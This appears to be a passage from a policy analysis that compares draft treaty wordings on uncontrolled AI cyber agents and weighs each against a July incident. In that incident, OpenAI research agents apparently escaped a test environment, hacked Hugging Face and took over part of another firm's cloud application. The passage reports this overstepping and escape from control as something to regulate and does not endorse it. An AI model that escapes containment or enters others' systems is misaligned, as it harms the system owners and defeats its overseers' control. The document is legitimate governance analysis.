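Countries could disagree about whether Hugging Face is critical infrastructure, because the UN's non-binding norms on state behaviour in cyberspace let each country decide which infrastructure it considers critical. The EU's main cybersecurity directive includes cloud providers and data centres among its highly critical sectors, which might cover a company that hosts other people's AI models. A government that counts only services such as power stations and hospitals would exclude it. It is also doubtful that the agents "disrupted"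 anything, because OpenAI describes an intrusion and the loss of some data at Hugging Face.

The UN's experience with similar wording is discouraging. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, a study by the European think tank interface, argues that existing norms can be too ambiguous to apply in practice. The norm on critical infrastructure addresses operations that a state conducts or "knowingly" supports, so it would not cover agents that nobody had directed. The study proposes seven warning signs of an irresponsible state operation, one of which, "lacking or losing operational control", describes the July incident much better than the norm does.

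Under a bare ban, the United States would decide first whether its own company had crossed the line. Hugging Face is also based there, so no other government would have an obvious victim to speak for. The parties could later agree on what the words mean, but by default this would require consensus, which the United States could block. The bare ban is the easiest draft to sign because it commits a government to so little. It would still help in a blatant case, such as when a company knowingly left an agent running after the agent had shut down a city's water supply.

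### A purpose or effect test

> No party shall permit anyone to operate a cyberoffensive agent that has no protective or other peaceful purpose, or that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, whatever its purpose.

The first half of this draft borrows the purpose test from the Biological Weapons Convention. The second half adds a test of results, to cover AI agents that cause harm their operators did not intend.

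The July incident would probably pass both. OpenAI ran the evaluation for a protective purpose, to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed. The agents were looking for answers to the evaluation and were not trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The intrusion also did not seriously disrupt anything that most governments would call critical.

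This is a bad result for a rule meant to stop AI from getting out of control. A purpose test suits anthrax because the main danger is what people intend to do with it. With AI agents, the danger may be harm that nobody intends, so the cases that worry the campaigners will tend to pass the test. The draft also doesn't specify whose purpose counts, though in July the result would have been the same whether it was the company's or its agents'.

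The effect test has a different weakness, in that nobody can apply it until the harm is done. A developer deciding whether its test environment is secure enough can't know whether an escape would reach a hospital. A lower threshold would catch more cases. The IDAIS wording might cover the July breach if the cost of investigating and repairing it counts as a serious financial loss. The World Economic Forum wording clearly covers the breach. Read literally, though, it would also stop companies from using AI to attack their own systems in search of weaknesses, so it needs an exception for attacks the system's owner has permitted.

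Military powers would find this draft much harder to accept than the bare ban. An AI agent that an army keeps ready to shut down an enemy's power grid has no protective purpose as the biological convention understands it, since that convention does not let a state keep germs for retaliation. Governments with large cyber forces would either refuse to sign or insist on exempting those forces, and an exemption would remove most of what the purpose test adds. The draft addresses deliberate attacks more clearly than the bare ban does, but it still leaves each government to judge its own compliance.

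### A fixed core with an annex

> 1. Each party shall prevent the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure.
>
> 2. "Release" includes escape from a test environment. A release is "uncontrolled" if the agent enters someone else's computer system without authorisation from that system's operator, regardless of intent. "Critical infrastructure" includes at least electricity, water, hospitals and emergency services.
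>
> 3. An annex shall set the tests for deciding which agents are capable of such disruption, and may add other infrastructure. The parties shall adopt it within twelve months of the treaty entering into force.
>
> 4. A technical panel shall review the annex every six months. If the parties cannot reach consensus on adopting or changing it, they may decide by two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the parties that host frontier developers and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party after ninety days.
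>
> 5. Until the annex takes effect, any agent built on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as capable. Developers shall isolate such agents whenever they run them with reduced safeguards, and shall report any escape to their government and to those affected within 24 hours of discovering it. Signatories shall apply this paragraph provisionally from signature.

Paragraph 2 contains the core, which the parties could change only by amending the treaty. Paragraph 4 follows the adjustment procedure of the Montreal Protocol, and paragraph 5 uses the EU's threshold as a temporary substitute for proper tests. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits provisional application, so the interim rule could apply without waiting for ratifications, which have held up the test ban for thirty years. Some constitutions might still prevent governments from applying the rule before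 their parliaments approve the treaty.

On this wording, the agents' escape in July was a release. It was uncontrolled from 9 July at the latest, when an agent took over part of an application on another company's cloud service, according to OpenAI. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, so the training almost certainly exceeded 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't matter whether Hugging Face is critical infrastructure, because the Global Call's phrase "capable of" refers to what the agent could do rather than to what it hit. If the wording were "that disrupt", as in the bare ban, the escape would not qualify.

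The United States would not automatically have broken the treaty. International courts usually read a duty to prevent something as a duty to take reasonable steps, so its compliance would depend on whether the government had required developers to isolate such agents and checked that they did.

This draft still has loopholes. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. If the 24 hours start when any employee notices an escape, the report would have been due in May. If they start when the company understands what has happened, it would have been due on about 20 July, nearly eight weeks later. An operator could also avoid the ban by authorising its agent in advance to go anywhere. Requiring the permission of the system's owner would prevent that, but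 it would also outlaw spying and sabotage by states that use AI agents. The draft does not ban those operations if the state authorises them. This is a large gap, but military powers probably would not consider the text without it.

Someone would also have to establish the facts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI commissioned the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the first escapes in May or the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. A treaty's technical panel would need the power to choose its own dates and see the company's records, and neither companies nor governments would easily grant it.

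The procedure is fast for a treaty but slow compared with AI progress. If an incident exposed a gap in the annex just after a review, the parties would wait up to six months for the next review and another ninety days for the change to bind them. With a four-month doubling time, models' time horizons would grow almost fivefold in those nine months. The procedure would be quicker if it followed the EU's more closely, so that the panel's changes took effect unless a majority of the parties objected. But governments would then be giving experts a power that governments have rarely given anyone.

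### Who would have to give up a veto

| | Bare ban | Purpose or effect test | Core and annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the July incident covered? | Arguable on nearly every term | Probably not | Yes |
| Who decides? | Each government; later the parties, by consensus | Each government; later the parties, by consensus | National authorities under fixed definitions; the parties vote on the annex |
| When does it start to work? | At once for blatant cases, otherwise when the parties agree | At once for deliberate attacks, after the harm for accidents | From signature, through the interim rule |
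| Likely consent | Widest | Weak among states with large cyber forces | Weakest among states that host frontier developers |
| Who loses a veto over later definitions? | Nobody | Nobody | Every party, but mainly the United States and China |

The consensus rule protected the United States and Russia at November's autonomous weapons conference, since they could not have blocked a decision that needed only a two-thirds vote. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted in October for the UN General Assembly's call for negotiations on those weapons, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. A government that has just lost by that margin will be reluctant to let the same states decide what its AI companies may do.

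The two separate majorities in paragraph 4 are meant to reassure such a government, but how well they do depends on which countries count as hosts of frontier developers. If only the United States and China qualify, a majority requires both, so each keeps its veto. If seven countries qualify, four votes are enough, and the two leading powers can lose even when they vote together. Negotiators would therefore fight hard over the definition of "frontier". If votes were weighted by computing power, as the ozone parties first weighted theirs by CFC consumption, the United States would probably have a veto of its own.

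*The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, starts from sharp differences between developed and developing countries over what makes AI dangerous. A developing country where most people pay by mobile phone might care more about payment networks than about power stations. Paragraph 3 would let it propose adding payment networks to the annex, and the second majority would stop the host countries from deciding the matter alone.

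If the leading powers refused to be outvoted, supporters could give up majority voting and keep the rest. The interim rule would then apply until the parties agreed on an annex by consensus. A government that wanted looser rules for its companies would have to persuade the others, as countries that wanted CFCs for inhalers had to. The United States and China would both keep a veto, but they could no longer use it to leave the prohibition undefined. The drawback is that a crude threshold might stay in place for years, missing small specialised models while covering many harmless ones.

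The two governments would still have to accept the interim rule at the start, but it is less demanding than it may seem. OpenAI has announced that it is building more isolated test environments and restricting their access to the internet, so a leading developer already plans to do much of what paragraph 5 would require. The rule would add a legal duty on its competitors to do the same, and a deadline for telling the victims.
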